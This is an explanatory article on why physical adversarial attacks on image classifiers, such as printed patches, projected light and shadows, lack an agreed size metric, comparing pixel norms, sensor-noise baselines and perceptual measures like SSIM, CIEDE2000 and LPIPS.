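# Measuring the size of physical adversarial attacks: why light and printed patches have no agreed metric

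## Background: digital attacks, physical attacks and pixel norms

An adversarial attack on an image-recognition system is a deliberate change to the system's input that causes an error, such as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the pixel values of an image file. In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene, the light or the camera's view, using a sticker, paint or a lamp, for example. Researchers usually state the size of a digital attack as one number computed from the pixels, but they have no agreed number for physical attacks and describe their size in ways that readers often cannot compare.

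### Images as numbers

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels. In a greyscale image, each pixel is one number for brightness, usually a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In a colour image, each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks, has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Many papers divide these numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses this scale, so a greyscale pixel that goes from white to black changes by 1 rather than 255.

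A classifier takes such a list and returns a label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model gives a wrong output. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition close to this one and notes that much of the literature uses a narrower one, limited to small changes to images that the model had classified correctly. The narrower definition goes back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues changed the pixels of correctly classified images so slightly that people typically could not tell the new images from the originals, but the classifier gave the new images different labels.

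Write x for the unaltered image (the reference image), y for its correct label, f for the classifier and δ for the list of changes, one for each number in the image. The attacker then looks for a δ that meets two conditions:

f(x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that reduces the list of changes to one number. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t replaces the left-hand condition with f(x + δ) = t.

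Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, because the correct answer changes too. Researchers therefore gave attacks a budget, a limit on how much they could change each image, within which the correct answer was supposed to stay the same.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as finding the smallest δ that causes an error, so each successful attack has its own size. Benchmarks mostly fix ε in advance instead and measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every permitted change. Evaluators can't try every permitted change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that they run strong attacks and count the images the model still labels correctly, so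 the published figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

### Four pixel norms

The usual norms come from one formula, in which n is the length of the list and p is a number that the researcher picks:

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 or 2 gives L1 or L2, and the formula approaches L-infinity as p grows without limit. L0 counts the changed values. It is also called a norm, but strictly it isn't one, because doubling every change doesn't change the count.

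- L0 = how many pixels changed at all
- L1 = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|, the sum of the changes
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images
- L-infinity = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

Take a greyscale image of four pixels, each with the value 100, and alter it in three ways.

| New pixel values | Change δ | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
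| 108, 108, 108, 108 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| 116, 100, 100, 100 | 16, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 132, 100, 100, 100 | 32, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

In a four-pixel image, brightening every pixel by 8 and brightening one pixel by 16 are equal changes in L2. The single-pixel change is twice as large as the overall change in L-infinity, half as large in L1, and a quarter as large in L0. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8 can therefore make only the overall change, while one with an L0 budget of one pixel can make only the single-pixel change. The choice of norm thus determines which kinds of attack count as small.

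The size of an attack can't be interpreted without its norm and scale, and conventions for calculating it also differ. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three values differs, while the L0 formula in *Foolbox* (2017), a software package for testing models, counts each value separately, so one altered pixel can count as three. *Foolbox* also reports a mean squared distance, which divides the sum of squares by the length of the list and takes no root. The brightening by 8 in the table is 16 in L2 on the 0–255 scale. On the 0–1 scale, it is about 0.063 in L2 and about 0.001 as a mean squared distance.

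### Eight out of 255

The most common budget is 8/255 in L-infinity, which lets the attacker raise or lower every number in the image by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it for CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained a network on attacked images to harden it, and the network labelled 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly but only 45.8% under their strongest attack. Croce and colleagues later used the same budget for CIFAR-10 in a public leaderboard, along with a budget of 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, they used 4/255 in L-infinity.

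The values have barely changed since, so results from different years can be compared. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, defaults to 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much ordinary accuracy models lose in becoming robust, also reports results at 8/255, 4/255 and 0.5. The best entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scored about 67% in 2021. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record from 71% to 74%. The robust models compared in *VanillaBench* score from 27% to 64%, and the ten leaderboard models in *Auto-ART* from 43% to 71%.

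A budget in one norm cannot be converted into a budget in another. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the full L-infinity budget of 8/255, the L2 size of the change is about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. But within that L2 budget, the attacker could change a single value by half its range, which is about sixteen times the L-infinity limit.

### Attacks in front of the camera

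*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital attacks, which happen after the camera has formed its image, from physical attacks, which happen before. A physical attacker therefore chooses a pattern but never sets a pixel value. The captured pattern differs from the designed one, sometimes a great deal, because the printer or lamp, the distance, the angle, the daylight and the camera's processing all affect the result.

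Faint changes are the most likely to be lost when an attack moves from a digital image to the physical world. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner showed they could make an ImageNet classifier fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one step in 255 that nobody could see. Such a change is unlikely to survive being printed and photographed. *VIPA* (2026), a paper on projector attacks, notes more generally that real image capture easily erases subtle perturbations. Physical attackers therefore mostly use patterns strong enough for a camera to pick up, which people can often see too.

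The most common form is the patch, a high-contrast printed pattern that covers a limited area on or near an object. Wei and colleagues list patches on spectacle frames, hats, T-shirts and stop signs. Some patches look meaningless, while others, such as cartoon stickers on a face, look ordinary. Painted camouflage covers more of the object. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a texture that an attacker wraps or paints over a three-dimensional surface, such as a car body, so that it works from more than one side.

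Other attacks use light. A projector attack changes an object's appearance with projected light, and *CAPAA* (2025) stresses that it needs no physical contact with the object. Attackers have also shone laser pointers at objects, and have used mirrors, filters and shaped cutouts to throw spots of reflected light onto traffic signs. Others block light instead. One team cast triangular shadows on signs and reported a 95% success rate. Surveys classify shadows differently. Wang and colleagues group them with lasers, among the attacks that leave the object unmodified, while Wei and colleagues count them as a type of patch. It is therefore unclear whether a measure designed for one of these families would cover shadows.

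A few attacks target the camera. Translucent stickers on the lens blur part of every picture, and rapidly modulated LED light can leave stripes in an image even though a person in the same room sees none.

### Three meanings of magnitude

How to measure an attack's size depends on whether the goal is to check if two robustness results are comparable, to determine how much the attacker changed in the physical world, or to judge whether a person would notice.

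A shared budget is enough to make results comparable, and pixel norms work well for setting one. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines the rules for an attacker by a distance function and a threshold, and notes that norms are practical distance functions because they do not depend on the task and are easy to compute. Rando and colleagues, who think the field has since moved on to problems it cannot define, describe the norm budget as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness that let researchers compare methods numerically. The budget can serve this purpose even when the change is visible. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) says that ε should be as large as possible while the image keeps its class, and calls the exercise a "toy game" for basic research, not a model of real security. RobustBench defends norm robustness partly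 for benefits unrelated to attackers, such as better transfer learning and models that are easier to interpret.

The change to the scene is a different quantity from the pixel difference and has different units. A sticker has an area in square centimetres, and a projector adds a measurable amount of light to a surface. These quantities stay the same whichever camera or model is used, but the pixel difference can change. For example, the same sticker covers much of the frame from one metre away and only a handful of pixels from fifty metres.

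Whether a change is visible depends on the observer and what information they have. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish several limits that an attacker might face. An indistinguishable change is one that a person cannot detect even with the original for comparison. A content-preserving change may be obvious but must preserve the content; viewers of a pirated boxing match, for example, will tolerate odd cropping. A non-suspicious input only has to look like a real one, and there may be no original to compare it with. In their example of a disguise, the distance between the mask and the face beneath it matters only if the guard saw the face first. Most passers-by likewise have no image of the clean stop sign to compare with an altered one. Covertness, which papers often call stealthiness, is how unlikely a stated observer, in stated conditions, is to notice an attack or find it suspicious. Naturalness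 is how ordinary the object looks, whether or not people can see that someone altered it.

Researchers conflated these meanings early on. Mądry and colleagues wanted their set of permitted perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, and left better notions of similarity to future research. Guesmi and colleagues describe L0, L2 and L-infinity as metrics that researchers proposed to approximate how people perceive visual difference, though Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly. Croce and colleagues instead justify the standard thresholds by saying that the true label should stay the same, but sometimes it changes. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90%, because roughly one image in ten no longer fitted its original label. Since changes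 within this budget can alter how people label an image, the budget is not a threshold of visibility.

The size of a physical attack can mean how much it changes pixel values, how much area it covers or how noticeable it is to people, and these can differ widely. An infrared laser, for example, can alter what a camera records while remaining invisible to a passer-by. Much of the disagreement over the size of physical attacks comes from using one number for all three meanings. Suppose a white sticker covers a twentieth of a stop sign and looks like ordinary litter. Three readers could describe this attack differently without contradicting one another. One calls it enormous because its L-infinity norm is close to the maximum, another calls it small because it covers little of the sign, and a third calls it covert because nothing looks odd from the kerb.

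## What pixel norms assume, and what they say about a patch or a change of light

An example shows how much the measured size of a patch or a change of light can depend on the pixel norm used. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 1, which makes 150,528 values in total.

### Three changes to one photograph

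Suppose an attacker can alter this photograph with noise, a patch or extra light. The noise raises or lowers every value by 8/255. The patch is 50 by 50 pixels and changes every value it covers by 0.5, half the full range. The light raises every value by 20/255.

When k values all change by the same amount a, the L2 norm is a × √k. The noise therefore has an L2 norm of (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2. The patch changes 7,500 values by 0.5 each, so its norm is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43.3. The norm of the brightening is about 30.4, provided that it pushes no value above 1.

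| Change | Pixels changed (L0) | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 8/255 everywhere | 100% | 4,722 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| 50 by 50 patch, changed by 0.5 | 5% | 3,750 | 43.3 | 0.5 |
| Brightening of 20/255 everywhere | 100% | 11,806 | 30.4 | 0.078 |

In L0 the patch is the smallest change by a factor of twenty, and the noise and the brightening are tied. The patch is the largest change in both L2 and L-infinity, at 3.6 times the noise in L2 and 16 times in L-infinity. The order is different again in L1, where the patch is somewhat smaller than the noise and the brightening is much larger than both.

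The patch would have to shrink to about 14 by 14 pixels, or 0.4% of the picture, to match the noise in L2. No patch of this contrast, however small, fits within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so a benchmark with that budget excludes such patches.

Researchers usually class patches as L0 attacks instead. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ti-Patch* that an L0 limit doesn't restrict how strong each change is, so a camera can still pick it up. Their own budget is the number of values in the patch, so a pale grey patch and a black-and-white one of the same area would count as equally large.

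None of the four norms depends on whether a pixel gets brighter or darker, or on where it is in the picture. A uniform brightening of 8/255 would have the same score as the noise in every column of the table, though the brightening looks like a slightly longer exposure and the noise looks like grain. The difference between brightening and darkening matters physically because a lamp can only add light. *GhostImage* (2020), which studies light attacks on cameras, notes that norms measure both the same way, so its search for an attack pattern needs a separate penalty on darkening.

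### What a norm takes for granted

Using a pixel norm as the size of an attack means assuming that an unaltered reference image exists, that each pixel shows the same point of the scene in both images, that framing and resolution are fixed, and that changes with equal norms are equally visible. The first three assumptions hold when an attacker edits an image file, because the altered file is a copy of the original, but they can all fail when a camera photographs a physical attack.

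A researcher who puts a patch on a stop sign can photograph the sign before and after. But if the sign already had rust and old stickers, the reference could be that sign or a clean one, and the two choices give different norms. Sometimes there is no original, as in Gilmer and colleagues' example of spammers who draw an advertising image from scratch to get past a filter. A T-shirt printed with an adversarial pattern has the same problem, because nobody can say which ordinary T-shirt it was altered from.

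Alignment matters because norms compare pixels one by one. Gilmer and colleagues observed in 2018 that moving an image by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is a large change in any norm. Most photographs contain many edges, but suppose the 224-pixel photograph has only one, such as the side of a building against the sky, which runs straight from top to bottom with values that differ by 0.5 on its two sides. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes 224 pixels, or 672 values, by 0.5 each. The L2 norm of this change is about 13.0, larger than the noise's, and its L-infinity norm is 0.5, the same as the patch's.

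In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also cites spatial changes that can look realistic despite a large pixel distance. Misalignment also affects some more elaborate measures. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) used LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features, to compare an attack at 8/255 with ordinary image handling. The attack scored 0.067 on average, and a harmless two-pixel crop followed by resizing scored 0.074.

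Framing and resolution change the figures even when the scene stays the same. At 448 by 448 pixels, the patch in the example covers 100 by 100. L-infinity and the share of changed pixels do not change, but L2 doubles to 86.6 because four times as many values change by the same amount. Cropping the original photograph to 112 by 112 pixels around the patch leaves L2 at 43.3 but raises the share of changed pixels from 5% to 20%. Leonenkova and colleagues found that a patch designed for a small image filled too little of a high-resolution video frame, so they repeated the patch to cover the intended share.

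The assumption that equal norms mean equal visibility fails even for digital files. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce images that are all equally far from one original in L2 but differ greatly in how altered they look. *VeilLens* (2026), a study of visual privacy, compared two methods of altering street photographs, both limited to 8/255 in L-infinity. One had 7.7 times the LPIPS of the other. *VeilLens* attributes the gap to coverage, since the method with the higher LPIPS changed 99.3% of the pixels and the other changed 61.3%. Coverage may not fully explain the gap, because the L2 norms would have differed by only 27% if every altered value had moved by the full 8/255. The methods also distributed their changes differently across the picture, which cannot be measured with a pixel norm.

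Equal norms do not guarantee equal detection by software either. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, made 18,062 attacked images from CIFAR-10 photographs and ran two attack detectors on them. In one pair of images, the L2 norms were 10.717 and 10.728 and the other three norms were also nearly equal, yet both detectors flagged one image and missed the other. These norms are more than twenty times the usual L2 limit of 0.5, so the pair is weak evidence about faint attacks. Across the whole set, a classifier given only the L2 norm correctly predicted whether a detector would flag an image 82% to 83% of the time, compared with about 94% when it was given several measures.

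### Two photographs of an unattacked scene

Even a camera on a tripod does not record the same numbers twice. If random sensor noise has a standard deviation of 2/255 in each value, the noise in the difference between two photographs is √2 times as large, or about 2.8/255. Over 150,528 values, the expected L2 norm is about 4.3. The largest difference would typically be about 13/255, and nearly every pixel would differ at least slightly. Two photographs of an untouched scene can therefore be further apart than the standard L-infinity budget allows. Daylight can have a larger effect. If a cloud lowers every value in a mid-grey scene from 0.5 to 0.45, the L2 norm of the change is 19.4, well above that of the digital noise.

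Any physical measurement therefore needs a baseline, the distance between repeated photographs of the unaltered scene. The 50 by 50 patch, at 43.3, and the brightening, at 30.4, are both far above the sensor noise, but a gap in the clouds can change the pixels in the same way as a lamp. Averaging a hundred photographs from before the attack and a hundred from after it would cut sensor noise's contribution tenfold, to about 0.4, but would not remove a steady change in the daylight.

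The baseline is considerable even in a scanner, where the page is flat and the lighting fixed. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 attacked images, each 40 by 50 greyscale pixels, of the bubbles that voters fill in on paper ballots. They printed a black bar on each page to calibrate the contrast and aligned the scans with software. They also printed and scanned unaltered images that their four models had read correctly before printing. The models misread 3% to 6% of these scans, which a denoising network reduced to between 1% and 3%.

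Printing and scanning also changed the attack patterns. The root-mean-square difference between the digital and printed patterns ranged from 0.054 to 0.078, depending on the attack. For comparison, the L-infinity budget was 16/255, or about 0.063. For the L2 attack, the difference was 0.058, which over 2,000 pixels amounts to an L2 distance of about 2.6. This is more than the attack's entire L2 budget of 2.

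The ranking of the attacks by effectiveness also changed after printing. The L2 and L-infinity attacks worked best on digital files, where the L-infinity attack reduced the accuracy of one model, VGG-16, to zero. After printing, VGG-16 classified all the L-infinity images correctly, and the L1 attack was the most effective against three of the four models.

Kamal and colleagues had to set a separate "imperceptible" budget for each norm, which they did by a vote of six election security experts. Changing every pixel by the full L-infinity budget would produce a change with an L1 norm of about 125, but the L1 budget was only 20. This mismatch may be partly because the experts could choose from only six sizes in each norm, and the next L1 size after 20 was 200.

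### One alteration, many photographs

A physical attacker alters the scene once, and cameras then record it under many conditions, a variation that *AdvScene* (2026) calls a central challenge for physical attacks. Write s for the unaltered scene, s′ for the altered one, c for a full set of conditions, and I(s, c) for the resulting photograph. The pixel distance is then

D(c) = ‖I(s′, c) − I(s, c)‖

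Because c varies, D(c) has a distribution of values rather than a single value. A simulation can hold c fixed while replacing s with s′. Some conditions always change between two real photographs, so a researcher measures ‖I(s′, c₂) − I(s, c₁)‖ instead. The matching baseline is ‖I(s, c₂) − I(s, c₁)‖, the distance between two photographs of the unattacked scene.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built a version of this idea into the attack itself. They designed surface patterns for objects by simulating many camera distances, angles and lighting conditions, and defined the size of the change as an average:

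δ = E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original pattern, x′ is the altered one, and t is a randomly chosen transformation that turns a pattern into a picture of the object. E is the average over all the transformations, and d is straight-line distance in LAB, a colour space in which equal steps look roughly equal to people. The distance is between the pictures rather than the flat patterns because the classifier receives only the pictures.

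An ImageNet classifier labelled a 3D-printed adversarial turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints, so one fixed pattern can work under many conditions. But a wider range of conditions generally required a larger change. In simulation, the average distance per pixel was about a hundred times larger for three-dimensional objects (0.0059) than for flat images (0.000056), though the two tests also used different source material. The size of a physical attack therefore depends partly on how many situations its designer wanted it to work in.

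### Mean, maximum or something else

Anyone who wants a single figure has to summarise this distribution of norms across photographs. Suppose a lamp changes how a wall looks, and the change has an L2 norm of 5 in each of nine daylight photographs and 50 in one taken at dusk. The mean is 9.5, the median is 5 and the maximum is 50.

Athalye and colleagues used the mean, and *GhostImage* similarly minimises the expected norm of a randomly varying light pattern. The mean is a reasonable way to compare how much different attacks alter a classifier's input overall, but it depends on the mix of conditions and is hard to interpret unless they are reported. With five photographs at dusk instead of one, the mean for the lamp rises from 9.5 to 27.5, although the lamp is the same.

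For covertness, the largest values matter more, because one passer-by at dusk may be enough to expose the attack. The maximum over all possible conditions is not useful for a patch, because the patch fills the whole image when the camera is close enough. A high percentile over a stated range of conditions is more useful, such as the value that 95% of photographs stay below. Estimating that percentile takes far more than ten photographs.

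A single summary can also hide whether the attack worked in the photographs where it was small. If the lamp fools the classifier only at dusk, researchers could truthfully report a success rate of 10% and a median distance of 5 even if every success had a distance of 50. They could avoid this by reporting distances separately for successes and failures. Athalye and colleagues gave both a mean and a standard deviation for their success rates in simulation, but only a mean for distance, so readers cannot check whether the successes came from the larger changes.

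### The argument over keeping norms

Researchers keep using norms largely because they make claims about defences precise enough to test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that an attacker limited by a norm is "highly limited" and an imperfect match for real threats. But they argue that a claim about a defence is scientific only if an experiment could contradict it. If the claim is that a defence withstands every change with an L2 norm up to 1.5, one successful attack within that limit refutes it. An attack outside the limit may still matter, but it doesn't refute that claim.

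A budget also helps to catch faulty tests. An attacker with no limit could replace the image with a different one, so every defence must fail once the budget is large enough. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that if a defence seems to survive an unlimited attacker, it is a sign that the test is broken. Rando and colleagues describe robustness even to small norm-limited changes as still largely unsolved.

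Norms also allow proofs of robustness, called certificates. A certificate guarantees, absolutely or with high probability, that no change below a certain size will alter the model's label for a given image. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) shows how little a certificate in one norm may guarantee in another. An L2 certificate with radius r covers L-infinity changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. In the 224-pixel photograph, a radius of 0.5 covers L-infinity changes up to about 0.0013, a third of one step out of 255. It does not cover a change of 0.5 in all three colours of a single pixel, and it is unlikely to cover rotations or shifts. A certificate also does not show whether someone has already attacked the image, since an attacked image can have a certificate for its wrong label.

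The main objection to norms is that few real attackers have to keep their changes within a norm limit. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need a change indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. An attacker who wants to make a self-driving car crash could put a bag over a stop sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Yet papers often justified norm limits with the example of someone altering the sign almost invisibly, and well over fifty papers on defences used such limits.

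Raising the budget would not solve this. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break this defence with L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background and left each digit readable, the defence failed every time. A budget large enough to allow these changes would also have let the attacker turn one digit into another, so no value of ε could have covered the attack and kept the correct answer fixed.

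Borji would drop the bound and count any change that leaves the correct label intact, whether or not people can see it. Researchers would then plot a model's accuracy against the strength of the change, but they would still need a scale for strength. Degrees would work for rotation, but not for comparing a rotation with a sticker or a lamp.

The case for pixel norms is much weaker for physical attacks than for digital ones. It depends on being able to check that an attack stayed within its limit, and on proofs that cover every change within that limit. Someone using a sticker or a lamp cannot guarantee that every pixel changes by at most 8/255, and an evaluator cannot confirm it, because two photographs of the untouched scene may already differ by more.

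Carlini and colleagues also defend norm tests on the more modest ground that a model which fails against norm-limited changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. The ballot experiment gives this some support. VGG-16 failed completely against the digital L-infinity attack. It withstood the printed version, but the printed L1 attack reduced its accuracy to 71%. The digital test correctly showed that the model was fragile, but it poorly predicted which attack would still work after printing.

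## Computed measures of visible difference

Pixel norms are a poor guide to what people see, so researchers often report other measures alongside them. Engineers outside security research developed most of these to judge compressed photographs, printed colours or restored images. Full-reference measures compare an attacked image with the unaltered original, while no-reference measures use only the attacked image.

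### Mean squared error and PSNR

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between two images:

MSE = (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) / n

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts this average on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255, Hsu (2005) gives the formula as

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / √MSE)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and halving every pixel difference adds about 6 decibels. In the 224-pixel photograph from the earlier example, the PSNR is 30.1 decibels for the noise of 8/255, 22.1 for the brightening of 20/255 and 19.1 for the patch.

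The MSE is the squared L2 norm divided by n, so for images of the same size, MSE, PSNR and L2 always rank changes in the same order. PSNR therefore has the same limitations as L2, except that it stays roughly the same when both images are enlarged.

### SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, assumed that human vision is adapted to picking out the structure of a scene, and proposed measuring how much of that structure a distortion destroys. Their structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images through a small window that slides across both. In each position it uses the average brightness μ of each image, the contrast σ (the standard deviation of the brightness) and the covariance σxy, which is high when the two patterns rise and fall together:

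SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)]

The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1, keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. The score for the whole image is the average over all positions, and identical images score 1.

If every pixel of a plain wall has the value 0.5, brightening them all by 8/255 adds no pattern, and SSIM is 0.998. If a random half of the pixels go up by 8/255 and the rest go down by the same amount, SSIM falls to about 0.48 because the change adds a pattern. On a surface with strong texture (σ = 0.2), the same noise gives an SSIM of about 0.99. The MSE is identical in all three cases. SSIM fits everyday experience better than MSE here, since grain shows on a bare wall and disappears in foliage. In a standard demonstration with five distorted copies of one photograph, the MSE stays between 215 and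 225 while SSIM ranges from 0.671 to 0.989.

SSIM is averaged over the image, so a small patch lowers the score only slightly. With a common window size of 11 by 11 pixels, the 50 by 50 patch affects only about 7% of the window positions. Even if SSIM were zero in all of them, the image would score 0.93. Many implementations also convert images to greyscale first, so a change of hue that leaves brightness the same does not affect the score.

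### CIEDE2000

CIEDE2000, or Delta E, is a formula for measuring how different two colours look. Manufacturers use it to check the colour accuracy of screens and printed materials. It converts each colour to LAB, a colour space with one coordinate for lightness and two for colour. It then combines the differences in lightness, colour strength and hue, with weights that vary across the colour space because people notice some shifts more easily than others.

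Unlike PSNR or SSIM, the result has a usual reading in terms of what people see, which Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, summarise:

| CIEDE2000 | Usual reading |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | The difference is invisible |
| 1 to 2 | Visible on close inspection |
| 2 to 10 | Visible at a glance |
| Above 10 | The colours are different |

These thresholds apply to one colour beside another. Comparing an altered photograph with the original gives thousands of colour differences, one for each pair of matching pixels, and a researcher has to combine them into one number. Suppose a square spot of light 22 pixels wide changes the colour beneath it by 40 units and leaves the rest of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph unchanged. The spot covers about 1% of the picture, so the average difference is about 0.4, which would count as invisible on the usual scale. The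 95th percentile is zero. Reporting the difference inside the spot along with the spot's area would avoid this problem.

Papers also combine the pairs in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) reports accumulated colour distances of 91 to 153 per image. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports values of 0.66 to 1.02. These are probably not on the standard CIEDE2000 scale, though a reader could easily assume they are and conclude that the changes are invisible. The PSNR of the attack with the lowest value implies a typical change of about 10 steps in 255, which would move a mid-grey by about 3.7 CIEDE2000 units.

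Attackers can also use the formula to limit how much they change an image. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), limiting colour distance instead of a pixel norm allows changes with a larger norm to stay imperceptible.

### LPIPS

LPIPS stands for learned perceptual image patch similarity, although a higher score means a larger difference. Both images go through a neural network already trained to classify photographs, often an older one called AlexNet. At several layers, the network turns an image into a grid of features, numbers that respond to edges, textures or more complex shapes. LPIPS compares the two sets of features:

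LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′))‖²

Here φₗ are the features at layer l, on a grid of Hₗ by Wₗ positions, and wₗ contains one weight for each kind of feature. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each feature difference by its weight. The inner sum runs over the grid positions and the outer sum over the layers.

The weights in LPIPS are trained to predict which of two distorted images people judged closer to a reference image. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), network features predicted such judgments much better than earlier measures like PSNR and SSIM, even when the network had learned without labels. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS also correlates well with whether people report that an attacked image differs from the original.

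An LPIPS score has no physical unit and depends on the network used to compute it. Like SSIM, LPIPS averages over positions, so a small, obvious object can have little effect on the score.

### Scores without a reference image

NIQE, a common no-reference score, compares statistics of fine brightness variation in an image with those of a collection of good photographs. A lower score means a closer match. CLIP-IQA uses a model trained on captioned images to calculate whether an image fits a description such as "good photo" better than its opposite. Researchers have also trained a no-reference score on people's ratings of how natural attacked objects look.

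None of these scores shows whether anyone altered the image. They are closer to measuring naturalness than the size of a change, and NIQE and CLIP-IQA measure the naturalness of the photograph, not of the object in it. A grainy photograph of an ordinary street can therefore get a worse NIQE score than a sharp photograph of an attacked sign.

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the distribution of network features in a set of attacked images with the distribution in a set of clean ones, so it cannot score a single image.

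### Different scores within one budget

Zhao and colleagues compared 23 transfer attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. An attacker designs a transfer attack on one model and uses it against another. As a baseline, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes an image in many small steps. Every attack had an L-infinity budget of 16/255.

PSNR ranged from 24.2 to 28.1, SSIM from 0.54 to 0.75 and LPIPS from 0.175 to 0.400. Changing every pixel by the full budget of 16/255 gives a PSNR of about 24.05, the lowest possible within the budget. So some attacks used almost the whole budget, while PGD's mean squared error was less than half the maximum.

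The attacks also ranked differently depending on the measure. One attack, RFA, had the best SSIM (0.751) but the second-worst PSNR (24.5). Zhao and colleagues attribute the high SSIM to changes that follow the shapes already in the picture instead of breaking them up. RFA could therefore appear to be the most covert attack in the comparison or the second least covert, depending on which score is used.

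*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports nine measures for 1,000 photographs, again at 16/255. Besides the measures above, it uses MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several scales; DISTS and TOPIQ-FR, two more comparisons based on neural networks; and LF, the average change in the coarse, low-frequency part of the image. The table gives the results for PGD and two transfer attacks, MI-FGSM and OPS.

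| Measure | Better score | PGD | MI-FGSM | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | – | 32.0% | 42.9% | 96.1% |
| PSNR | Higher | 28.6 | 26.9 | 26.2 |
| MS-SSIM | Higher | 0.953 | 0.923 | 0.879 |
| LPIPS | Lower | 0.155 | 0.289 | 0.293 |
| DISTS | Lower | 0.172 | 0.215 | 0.276 |
| TOPIQ-FR | Higher | 0.741 | 0.606 | 0.440 |
| LF | Lower | 0.0164 | 0.0228 | 0.0337 |
| NIQE | Lower | 8.29 | 13.08 | 6.75 |
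| CLIP-IQA | Higher | 0.552 | 0.513 | 0.526 |
| FID | Lower | 40.9 | 59.9 | 143.2 |

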